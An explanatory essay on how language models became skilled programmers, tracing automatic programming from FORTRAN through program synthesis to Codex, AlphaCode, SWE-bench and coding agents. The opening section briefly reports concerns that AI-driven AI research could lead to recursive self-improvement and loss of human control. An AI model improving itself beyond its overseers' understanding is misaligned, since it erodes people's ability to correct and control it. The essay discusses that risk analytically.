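# AI's early skill at software engineering and what it means for automating AI research

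## Writing code, engineering software and doing AI research

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, including the text of computer programs. Models of this kind became strong programmers before they became reliable at most other skilled work, and the companies that build them now use them to write much of their own software. AI systems are themselves software, so many people in the field expect AI to take on a large part of the work of improving AI. Some of them think this will be one of the first seriously dangerous things AI systems can do. Their argument runs in five steps:

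1. Language models became skilled at programming early, ahead of most other professional work.
2. AI research is largely software work.
3. AI systems that program well can therefore take over much of AI research.
4. Handing that work to AI speeds up AI progress.
5. Fast progress of this kind is dangerous, because AI systems may outgrow people's ability to understand and control them.

"AI research" in this argument means all the work of making AI systems better, including engineering. Companies often call it research and development. Because the term includes engineering, much of AI research is software work almost by definition, but it is an open question how much the pace of progress depends on that work.

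AI companies make versions of this argument themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces a path from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to a possible future system that designs and builds its own successor, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers this neither achieved nor inevitable, and warns that it might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher and concedes that safety work may not keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more guarded. It lists AI that speeds up AI research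 as one way progress could accelerate before 2030, but describes progress continuing at its current rate or stalling as also plausible.

Any of the five steps can be true without the next one being true. A laboratory might have AI do most of its programming and still wait just as long for its experiments, because experiments need scarce computers. Or AI progress might speed up, and the development of safety methods might speed up with it.

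### How a language model learns to program

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, whereas a language model gets its abilities from examples, through a method called deep learning. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the model is a network of simple processing units, and adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

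In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The token that actually comes next is the right answer. This repeats for weeks or months, on specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), over an enormous body of writing that includes program code. For one set of small trial models, the AI company Hugging Face used a mixture of 70 per cent educational web pages, 20 per cent Python code and 10 per cent mathematics. By continuing half-finished programs, a network learns the grammar of programming languages and many of the habits of programmers.

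Later training stages, together called post-training, turn this predictor into something useful. One that matters especially for programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model using automatic checks. The model receives a task, such as writing a function, and produces many attempts. A separate program runs each attempt against a set of tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that similar attempts become more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, but the method needs verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a machine can check quickly and cheaply. It also rewards only what the tests check, so an untidy or fragile program that passes earns as much reward as a good one.

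A trained model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers add software, known as scaffolding, that runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. The model and scaffolding together are called an agent. A coding agent reads files, edits code, runs it and corrects its mistakes, repeating these steps until the task is done.

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated once models score close to 100 per cent, or somewhat lower if some of the questions are faulty. After that, its scores no longer show which models are better. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results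 often overstate how useful a system is in practice because real work is messier than test questions. Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time.

### Four kinds of work on one training program

People who say that AI can "code" may mean writing a function to a clear specification, engineering software, machine-learning engineering, or research. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a project that involved all four. It is an unusually frank account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model with three billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens of text. The training program had a bug, needed a new feature and ran too slowly, and the company also had to decide what was worth training.

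The language model SmolLM3 was too large for the memory of one GPU, so the training program split it across two. Each part should have started from its own random numbers, but the program gave both the same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Once someone has described the fault this way, giving each part a different seed is a clearly specified coding task, and Hugging Face did it in two lines. Tasks like this are small and self-contained, and it is easy to tell when they are finished. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, call the smallest of them "function-level", and early benchmarks consisted almost entirely of these. HumanEval, for example, has 164 short Python problems, each with a written description of what the function should do.

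Working out that specification was much harder than meeting it. The program reported no problems and the training error kept falling. But after about a trillion tokens, the team noticed that SmolLM3 was scoring worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. They had already tested nearly everything else that differed between the two, so they mainly suspected the splitting of the model. They trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the version with the split did worse. They then restarted the whole run.

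Software engineering involves deciding what to do when the specification is unclear. The data loader, the part of the SmolLM3 program that fed text to the GPUs, read each document from start to finish, so a single long, low-quality file of code could fill an entire batch and make the training error jump. The program needed to shuffle the pieces. Hugging Face could make the data loader fetch pieces at random, at the risk of using more memory, or shuffle all the text beforehand, which took about an hour. The team shuffled beforehand because its reserved time on the computers was already running. Either choice might have passed a test for shuffled text, but the two differ in how they affect the program later, and Hugging Face itself warns that too many shortcuts of this sort leave a patchwork that is hard to maintain.

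Google's engineers have a saying, quoted in the company's book on its own practices, that "software engineering is programming integrated over time." Code may have to last a few minutes or several decades. Over decades, nearly everything underneath a program changes, including the hardware, the operating system and the libraries of borrowed code it relies on. The work also changes with the number of people involved. Google's engineers cite Hyrum's Law, which says that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable detail of its behaviour, even details nobody promised. For instance, some programmers write code that relies on the order in which a certain kind of table lists its contents, and a harmless-looking improvement to the table then breaks their programs.

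Much of this work adds no new function. Engineers reorganise working code so that others can understand it, or move it from one version of a language to the next. Gu and colleagues cite a move between two versions of the language Scala that took a year. They also point out that success in reorganising code is hard to measure, since the aim is often to make the code easier to read or change later, and both depend on the project. Engineers' goals also become vaguer as they gain experience. At Anthropic, a newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced colleague has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

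Machine-learning engineering is software engineering for training runs, including their data and hardware. Much of it is ordinary. Vorushin, describing the job of research engineers at laboratories such as Google DeepMind, counts work on servers, data storage and queues as "classical" software engineering. The programs that train models are the furthest from this ordinary work, because writing them also requires understanding the science. Training also depends on chips that are expensive and scarce, and Vorushin calls the ability to program them well a rare skill.

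A slowdown in training SmolLM3 shows what the job is like. Within hours of the launch on 384 GPUs, the number of tokens processed per second collapsed. The team suspected the hardware. Monitoring data showed that the system was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower remote storage during training, so they copied the data onto disks inside each machine. The sudden drops continued and even became sharper. The team then reproduced them on every single machine they tried, which ruled out the hardware. Next they cut the planned length of the run from about three million steps to 32,000, and the drops shrank. The cause was the data loader, which was building an index that grew with every step. Trial runs had been too short to expose the problem. The team switched to an older, proven data loader, the one that later turned out to need shuffling.

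Nobody could have written a specification for that repair at the outset, but the goal was clear. The program had to process more tokens per second, and anyone could read that number off a screen. Research often lacks such a clear, measurable goal. It consists of deciding what to try and what to believe. Suppose the program is now correct, complete and fast, and the team is planning its next model. SmolLM3 was trained with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting the weights. Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, was trained with a newer method called MuonClip. The team has to decide whether to switch to the newer method or keep the current one and spend its effort on better data.

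Reasoning alone seldom answers such questions. Hugging Face notes, for example, that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, perhaps because the style is so narrow, even though one might expect the papers to be excellent training text. So researchers run small trials, known as ablations, in which they change one thing and keep everything else fixed. They can't test every possible change, and many changes interact, so they have to choose which ones to try. They also have to interpret the results. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Even the training error can be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower error than one trained on ordinary web pages because the text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Research judgement,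 which people in the field often call "research taste", is skill in choosing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust.

In a working laboratory, the four activities are hard to separate. Finding the seed bug took a controlled experiment, and a promising idea is worth little until someone builds it into a program that runs on hundreds of chips. OpenAI describes a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and merge what works into a main training run. A failure at any point can hold up the rest. There are also finer breakdowns, including one by the research group Epoch AI with more than sixty tasks.

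Trials also use computing power, or "compute". Training compute goes into the final model, and experiment compute goes into trying ideas. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts spending beyond the final run, including experiments at various scales, generating artificial training text, and training models that a company never releases. SmolLM3's main pretraining run took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). More than a hundred trials, together with the restart and the debugging, took another 161,280.

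Hugging Face's standard trial, training a model with one billion weights, took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. A faster programmer, human or AI, can prepare such a trial sooner, but the trial takes just as long to run unless the programmer also makes the training program faster.

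## Automatic programming before language models

Turning a clear specification into working code is the part of software work that people have tried longest to automate. For decades they called this "automatic programming", which meant having a machine write any part of a program that a person used to write. The part they had in mind changed with each generation of tools.

### From FORTRAN to The Last One

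Computers in the 1950s could follow only machine instructions, each of which performed a small step such as fetching a number or adding two numbers. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) listed the stages every problem had to go through, starting with analysis, programming and coding. Programming meant working out a procedure, and coding meant writing it in machine instructions. Hopper, who directed programming research at an early computer maker, wanted to automate the coding but thought the computer could not help with the analysis.

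Programming was expensive enough to be worth automating. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus put programming and debugging at up to three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. He led IBM's FORTRAN project, which began in 1954. FORTRAN let scientists write something close to ordinary algebra, which a program now called a compiler translated into instructions for IBM's 704 computer. Backus called this automatic programming. In its first published plan, IBM wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gave a more modest target of reducing coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work they had been.

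One early user took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 took six minutes to translate them into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, so he looked through them, found the faulty statement, rewrote it and ran the program again. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of debugging.

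FORTRAN's developers chose that example themselves, but broader figures soon followed. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that FORTRAN was producing more than half the machine instructions at about sixty sites with an IBM 704. The programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs on contract, found from its own records that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Few later automatic programming projects came so close to meeting their goals.

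Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in the 1960s that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who quotes the remark, considers it terrible career advice. Simon was working on the problem himself, and reported experiments with a "heuristic compiler" in *Artificial intelligence and self-organizing systems* (1962).

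In a 1960 essay, Simon also expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years" (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). But he distinguished what machines could do from how companies would use them. He reasoned that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers and only a hundred times faster than stenographers, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By that logic, programmers would become extinct only if computers had a bigger advantage in programming than in most other work.

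American job statistics support part of the forecast. They distinguish "computer programmers", who write code to someone else's design, from "software developers", who also work out what to build. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026) reports that each group had about 700,000 workers in 2000. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. Some of that shift may be a change of job titles, but the two groups together still grew from about 1.4 million to 2.1 million. These figures end before language models could do much of either job.

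Companies repeatedly promised to make programmers unnecessary. COBOL, a business language developed in 1959 and 1960, used English words so that inexperienced people could write programs. In 1981 a small British company sold a program called The Last One, whose creator said it would be the last program a human needed to write. Users picked options from menus, and it produced a program in BASIC. The same year James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which promoted "fourth-generation languages" for building business software. Gorelik credits that wave of products with producing spreadsheets, report builders and the database language SQL. These tools let many people do particular jobs without a programmer, but demand for programmers rose throughout the 1980s.

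Parnas (1985), a software engineer, concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. He was arguing that nobody could build reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and that automatic programming would not change this. The oldest paper he knew of on the subject dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Its author, Saul Gorn, proposed that they write a short code such as CLA and let the computer punch the holes. Programmers soon took this kind of program, called an assembler, for granted.

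Parnas did not think the next step up, to writing specifications, would change much. Writing a specification that describes a method for getting the answer is already programming. If the specification describes only the answer, the computer has to find a method itself, and Parnas expected the resulting program to be "woefully inefficient". The program would not necessarily be more reliable either, since in his experience people made mistakes in such specifications just as they did in programs.

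### Programs from proofs

Researchers in program synthesis were trying to do what Parnas doubted could be done. Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a formal specification or from examples of its inputs and outputs. In 1969 Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, showed how a computer that could prove theorems could also write programs. They treated the specification as a mathematical claim that a suitable output exists for every input. A constructive proof of that claim contains a method for computing the output.

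Suppose somebody wants a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The claim to prove is that there is always a number *z* such that *z* ≥ *a*, *z* ≥ *b*, and *z* equals either *a* or *b*. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that *a* ≥ *b*. Choose *z* = *a*. Then *z* ≥ *a*, because every number is at least as large as itself. Also *z* ≥ *b*, by the supposition, and *z* equals one of the two numbers.
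2. Suppose instead that *a* is less than *b*. Choose *z* = *b*. Then *z* ≥ *b* and *z* ≥ *a*, and *z* again equals one of the two numbers.
3. One of these suppositions is true of any two numbers, so a suitable *z* always exists.

The computer converts the proof into a program by using the split between cases as a test and the value of *z* chosen in each case as an output. The result is "if *a* ≥ *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". Anyone who trusts the proof can trust the program without testing it.

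Programs that repeat a step come from proofs by induction. To prove that every non-empty list of numbers has a largest member, the prover first proves it for a list with one number. It then proves that if every list of a certain length has a largest member, so does every list with one more number, because the extra number can be compared with the largest of the others. The program from this proof finds the largest number in a long list by first running itself on a shorter one.

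Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, described a related method. Their system, DEDALUS, repeatedly rewrote the specification according to fixed rules until it became a program. Many of the rules stated facts about numbers, lists or sets, so a person had to supply that knowledge before the system could handle a subject. Both methods also required a great deal of search, because at each step a prover can apply many rules to many formulas, and most of the choices do not contribute to a proof.

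Even a perfect prover guarantees only that the program meets its specification. If the example above had left out the condition that *z* equals *a* or *b*, the prover could have produced a program that returns the sum of the two numbers' absolute values. For 3 and 5 that program would return 8, which is at least as large as both. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list meets a sorting specification that requires only ascending order, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Even for finding the larger of two numbers, the specification is longer than the program.

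Parnas had tried to write full specifications for a real system. In 1977 two US Navy laboratories asked him to show that the methods academics recommended, including a precise formal specification for each part of a program, would work on one of the Navy's own programs. He expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. His team wrote complete and precise documents but struggled to make the decisions that went into them, because people often don't know what they want from a system until they have used it. The team overlooked difficult choices unless it had built something similar before. It even had trouble specifying a part that would keep the choice of mathematical model for the earth's shape hidden from the rest of the program.

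### Apprentices

Other researchers therefore tried to involve the user throughout. In *A Global View of Automatic Programming* (1973), Robert Balzer, of the University of Southern California, defined the field broadly as using a computer to help apply a computer effectively to a user's task, and admitted that this definition covered even text editors. In *Domain-Independent Automatic Programming* (1974), Balzer, Greenfeld and colleagues told their military sponsors that the research aimed for a "vast improvement" in the efficiency and quality of software production. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985), Balzer wrote that besides an automatic compiler, the field needed ways to obtain the specification and to check that it was the one the user intended.

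Charles Rich and Richard Waters, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had reached a similar view. *Automatic Programming* (1988) set out what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which people no longer need to program. A person who knows nothing about computers writes a brief request, and a system equipped only with knowledge of programming produces an efficient program on any subject, without further help.

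Rich and Waters considered this a myth. A system has to know something about a subject to understand a request. A system that knows only about programming can't interpret "Pay overtime at the usual rate", for example. The need for such knowledge is one reason some people thought programming required general intelligence. Rich and Waters also held that real requirements can't be complete at the start, because customers can't yet say what they really want, so much of the work would lie in changing requirements. A brief request also leaves out what the program should do when something goes wrong, and in some programs error handling makes up most of the code.

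Researchers could still make partial progress by giving up one of the hopes. They could make programming languages more powerful but leave them in the hands of programmers, automate everything within one narrow subject, or build an assistant for a human programmer. Rich and Waters took the third approach from the mid-1970s with a project called the Programmer's Apprentice. The apprentice was to handle routine details while the programmer made the larger decisions and checked its work. It drew on a library of clichés, their term for standard ways of doing common jobs such as searching a list, which the programmer could request by name and combine.

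The Programmer's Apprentice, which remained a research project, was also supposed to help people change old software. For that, it needed a record of why programmers had made their choices. But *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)* points out that writing down the reasons is tedious and thankless, and that programmers have to stop programming to do it.

### Programs from examples

Users who struggle to describe what they want can often give examples of it. In 1977 Phillip Summers published a method for constructing programs from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Suppose the input A gives A, the input A B gives B, and the input A B C gives C. Taking the first item solves the first pair. The second requires dropping one item before taking the first, and the third requires dropping two. Each solution is the previous one with an extra item dropped beforehand. Summers's method looked for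 regularities of this kind and turned them into a program that calls itself, which in this example returns the last item of a list of any length.

Summers's method needed well-chosen examples with a simple pattern. The general alternative was to try programs until one fitted the examples, but there were too many possible programs for that to be practical. In a language with only 20 instructions, there are 20 programs of length one, 400 of length two and 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, of length 10. A computer that tried a million programs per second would take about four months to try all the programs of length 10, and 130 years for those of length 12. A computer 20 times as fast could handle programs only one instruction longer in the same time. The 47-statement FORTRAN job came to about 1,000 instructions, and real instructions also have to specify which data they work on, which multiplies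 the possibilities again.

Failed attempts also gave little indication of how close the search was to a correct program, because a program with one wrong instruction may produce complete nonsense. Later systems made progress mainly by searching among far fewer programs.

In Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s, the programmer wrote most of the program and left holes for the system to fill. Suppose the programmer wants to double a number *x* by multiplying it by an unknown constant. Sketch might begin with the single test case *x* = 0, for which every constant works, and propose 5. A checker then looks for an input on which the proposal fails and finds *x* = 1, where the answer should be 2. Sketch adds this case to its tests and proposes 2, and the checker finds no further failure. A few well-chosen failures can rule out an enormous number of candidates.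 But the programmer still has to know the general shape of the solution and supply a specification or a slower, trusted program for the checker to use.

FlashFill restricted the search to one narrow kind of task. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft published the method in 2011, and the company built it into Excel in 2013. A user with a column of names types the desired result for one or two of them, and FlashFill fills in the rest. If "Ada Lovelace" becomes "AL", the user may want the initials. But a program that takes the first and fifth characters would give the same result, and so would one that always writes "AL". A second example, "Grace Hopper" to "GH", rules out both alternatives.

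FlashFill's programs could only perform text-editing operations, such as copying part of a cell and joining pieces together. This restriction let FlashFill keep track of many candidate programs. If there were 100 ways to produce the first half of a result and 100 ways to produce the second, it could store 200 pieces instead of 10,000 whole programs. It then favored the simpler programs. FlashFill was one of the few program synthesis systems that ordinary office workers used, and it worked because tidying a column of text needs only a very small programming language.

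DeepCoder, published in 2017 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge, used a neural network to guide the search. The researchers generated many small programs at random, recorded their inputs and outputs, and trained the network to guess from these which instructions a program contained. The search then tried the most likely instructions first. If the network narrows 20 instructions down to the right six, the number of programs of length 10 falls from 10 trillion to about 60 million, which a computer testing a million per second can go through in about a minute. DeepCoder was many times faster than the same search without the network, but its programs were only a few lines long, and the problems it solved were about as hard as the easiest ones on programming-contest websites.

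### What the early researchers expected

Backus had already connected automatic programming with AI in 1958. Working out an efficient program for a complex task seemed to him to require thinking. As machines became able to do more of this thinking, he expected people to request programs "with increasing ease and brevity". He also expected automatic programming to help research on thinking machines. Two colleagues at IBM were using FORTRAN to write a program to prove geometry theorems, which they expected to take 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements and produce about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people working on such programs felt that they could hardly have written them by hand. So software tools were already speeding up AI research, although people still designed both the tools and the experiments.

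Simon (1986), in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, still thought that progress would have to come from AI. He observed that compilers don't solve the problem of making sense of an unstructured situation. He thought software engineers would have to work with AI researchers or reinvent AI for themselves.

Simon and Backus were right about where the help would come from. The idea of an apprentice has also lasted well. Gorelik, who teaches computer science and uses a coding agent every day, finds that he and the agent divide the work almost exactly as Rich and Waters planned. This is only one programmer's experience, and it matches Rich and Waters's view of what people should do with such a system, but not their view of how the system would work.

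Early researchers expected to have to write down the system's knowledge themselves. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) lists "What does the system know?" as one of three basic questions in designing such a system. In Rich and Waters's own project, that knowledge was in a library that researchers had put together by hand. A language model learns comparable knowledge, about programming and about overtime pay, from its pretraining text. OpenAI's Codex, a language model that wrote short programs from English descriptions in 2021, had no library of clichés and no rules for proofs.

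By Parnas's definition, a request in English is another higher-level language. He predicted that a description without a method would lead to a hopelessly slow program, but that prediction has held up poorly, since language models were trained on many good methods and can often reuse one. His warning about mistakes in specifications still applies, because English is much easier to write than a logical formula but leaves more unsaid. DEDALUS required a formal specification, whereas a language model will accept a vague request and fill the gaps with guesses that the user may never notice.

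## From code completion to coding agents

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write short, rudimentary Python programs from English descriptions. OpenAI had not trained it to do this. It learned from some program code that happened to be in its pretraining text. When OpenAI later wrote 164 small programming problems as a test, GPT-3 solved none of them at the first attempt. But the researchers guessed that a similar model trained on far more code would do much better.

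### Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues described the result, a model called Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. After removing files that looked machine-generated, they had 159 gigabytes left. They trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of this code. The task was still to predict the next token. Starting from a model that had already learned English made training faster but didn't improve the final model, possibly because there was so much code.

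The researchers graded programs by running them. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because programs that look quite different can do the same thing. Each of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark comes with about eight unit tests, which check that the model's function returns the right output for particular inputs. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to published problems are easy to find.

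Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-J, a model half the size whose training text included some GitHub code, solved 11.4 per cent. Codex's success depended heavily on the problem. It wrote correct code to add one to every number in a list 90 per cent of the time, but to sum the odd numbers in even positions only 17 per cent of the time.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it writes a different program each time. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex wrote at least one correct program for about 70 per cent of the problems. Researchers report such results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, they generate a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the number that pass, *c*. Then

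pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all fail. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. All three fail in 56 of these, or 47 per cent, so pass@3 is 53 per cent. A simpler method gives each attempt a 20 per cent chance of success and calculates 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, but its estimates are too low on average. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and averaged the results over all the problems.

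A high pass@100 is useful only if the user can tell which of the hundred programs is correct. Tests make that easy, but a programmer halfway through a function often has none yet. The researchers therefore also tried picking the program the model gave the highest average probability per token. For a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, this raised the share of problems solved from 37.7 to 44.5 per cent. Using tests to pick the program raised it to 77.5 per cent.

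Codex did badly on instructions with many parts. The researchers tested this by chaining simple operations on a piece of text, such as making it lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can usually program five. Codex also imitated bad code, as one would expect from a system trained to continue a text in the same manner. If the program it was continuing contained subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models.

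Code completion, in which a model suggests the next lines while a person writes the program, suited a model with these weaknesses. On 29 June 2021, GitHub launched a preview of Copilot, a tool based on Codex that suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). The programmer could easily ignore a bad suggestion, and still decided what to write and whether it worked.

### A million attempts at one problem

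The AI company DeepMind automated the choice between attempts. Its system AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, entered programming contests. A contest problem describes a task in several paragraphs and gives a few examples of inputs and outputs. Competitors have to invent a method as well as write the code, and the organisers run each program against hidden tests. AlphaCode's main model had 41 billion weights. It had trained on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and then on past contest problems and their solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode worked as follows:

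1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the software added random labels for topic and difficulty to the problem description.
2. The software ran every program on the examples in the problem description and threw out those that gave a wrong answer. This removed about 99 per cent, but could leave tens of thousands.
3. A second model made up new inputs. The software ran the remaining programs on these and put programs with identical outputs in the same group.
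4. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The grouping helped because correct programs produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. In ten contests in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 per cent, slightly below the middle. On a separate set of problems, using a thousand times as much computing to generate a million programs per problem instead of a thousand raised the share it solved only from 21 to 34 per cent.

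Like earlier program synthesis systems, AlphaCode searched for a program that fits examples, but its candidates were better. A million random programs of contest length would almost certainly include no useful ones, but for about nine problems in ten, AlphaCode's model wrote at least one program that passed the examples.

The method relies on good tests, but Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30 to 60 per cent of the programs that passed every test were wrong. DeepMind generated extra tests for its own collection, which reduced the figure to 4 per cent.

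### Turning bug reports into tests

By 2024 HumanEval was nearly saturated, with the best method solving 94.4 per cent of its problems (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, *SWE-agent*, 2024). But HumanEval tests only self-contained functions, and most software engineering takes place inside large existing programs.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from ordinary maintenance work. GitHub users report bugs in posts called issues, and a programmer who has fixed a bug submits the change as a "pull request". Careful programmers also add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one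 failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its change counts as a solution if the new tests pass and the project's older tests, typically about 50, still pass. The projects have 438,000 lines of code on average, and the human programmers' fixes changed about 33 lines.

Claude 2, the best model in the first trials, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. It could not explore the code itself. A search program chose files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write the whole fix in one attempt. At one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmers had changed, it solved only 4.8 per cent, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

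### One run of a coding agent

Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent lets the model explore the project. At each step the model writes a short comment on what to do next and a single command, which the scaffolding runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench. The same model solved 1.3 per cent when it had to write each fix in one go.

One solved task was to fix a bug in requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Every web request names a method, usually GET. When a program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python displays as b'GET', the library sent the b and the quotation marks too, and servers returned a "404 Not Found" error.

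The issue named the file, sessions.py, and the faulty command. The agent searched for the file, found two copies, and opened the one that wasn't in a folder of automatically produced files. SWE-agent shows only 100 lines at a time, and the faulty command wasn't among the first 100, so the agent searched the file for it and jumped to line 428. It changed the code there to convert bytes into ordinary text first. It then wrote and ran a small script that sent a request with the method in bytes, and the server returned "200 OK". The agent deleted the script and submitted its change, which passed the project's tests.

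A reviewer might still have sent the change back. The library already had a function that did this conversion, and the human programmer had used it. Its name appeared near the top of sessions.py, in the lines the agent had displayed. The agent also ran its script only after the fix, so it never checked that the script failed on the old code.

Other tasks took more revision. From the fifth step on, the most common actions were editing the code and running it. Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent to reject edits with syntax errors, and more than half of all runs included at least one rejected edit. GPT-4 Turbo was poor at recovering from these. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent once the first try had failed. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21.

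The choice of commands made a large difference. On 300 of the simpler tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 per cent with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with SWE-agent's special commands for searching and editing. When SWE-agent showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, GPT-4 Turbo solved only 12.7 per cent, probably because irrelevant text distracts a model.

### Reinforcement learning and the tools of 2025

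Yang and colleagues improved the software around a model without changing its weights, but much of the later progress came from training. Codex and AlphaCode had learned mainly from programs written by people. Chen and colleagues had already assembled about 50,000 problems with automatic tests in 2021, drawn from contest websites and functions in open-source projects. But they used the tests only to remove faulty problems, then trained the model to reproduce existing solutions.

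Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tests to grade the model's own attempts, so the model can find methods that its examples did not contain. It also practices noticing and fixing its own mistakes, a process that finished human programs rarely show. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and described its training more openly. For programming problems, R1's reward came from running its programs against test cases.

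The same method can train agents. The agent is given a bug report to resolve, and the project's tests determine its reward. A whole run of searches, edits and trials counts as one attempt. Training then reinforces habits that lead to a working fix, such as running the tests before finishing.

In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which lets its Claude models read, edit and run code on a programmer's computer. OpenAI offered a similar tool, Codex CLI, reusing the name of its 2021 model. Before Claude Code, programmers at Anthropic mostly copied suggestions from a chatbot into their files, and Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its products and systems. By May 2026 Anthropic put the figure at more than 80 per cent. People still set the goals and reviewed the results, so Claude's share of the work was smaller than its share of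 the code.

### November 2025

Within about a week in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Many programmers remember this as the time when coding agents became good enough for serious work. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected these accounts on his blog, called it an "inflection point". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software company, had found the earlier tools halting and clumsy, but now found that an agent could work for an hour and produce a whole website that was flawed but credible. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, kept giving them jobs that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly.

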